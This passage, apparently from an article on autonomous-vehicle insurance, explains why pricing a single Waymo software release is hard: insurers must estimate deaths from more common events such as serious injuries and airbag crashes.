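Setting a price for one software version is even harder. Waymo's whole fleet would need 16 months on a single release to drive 275 million miles, and would have to do so without a death. An insurer therefore has to use more common events, such as serious injuries and airbag crashes, to estimate deaths, and assume that the ratio of deaths to these events will be similar in the next version.
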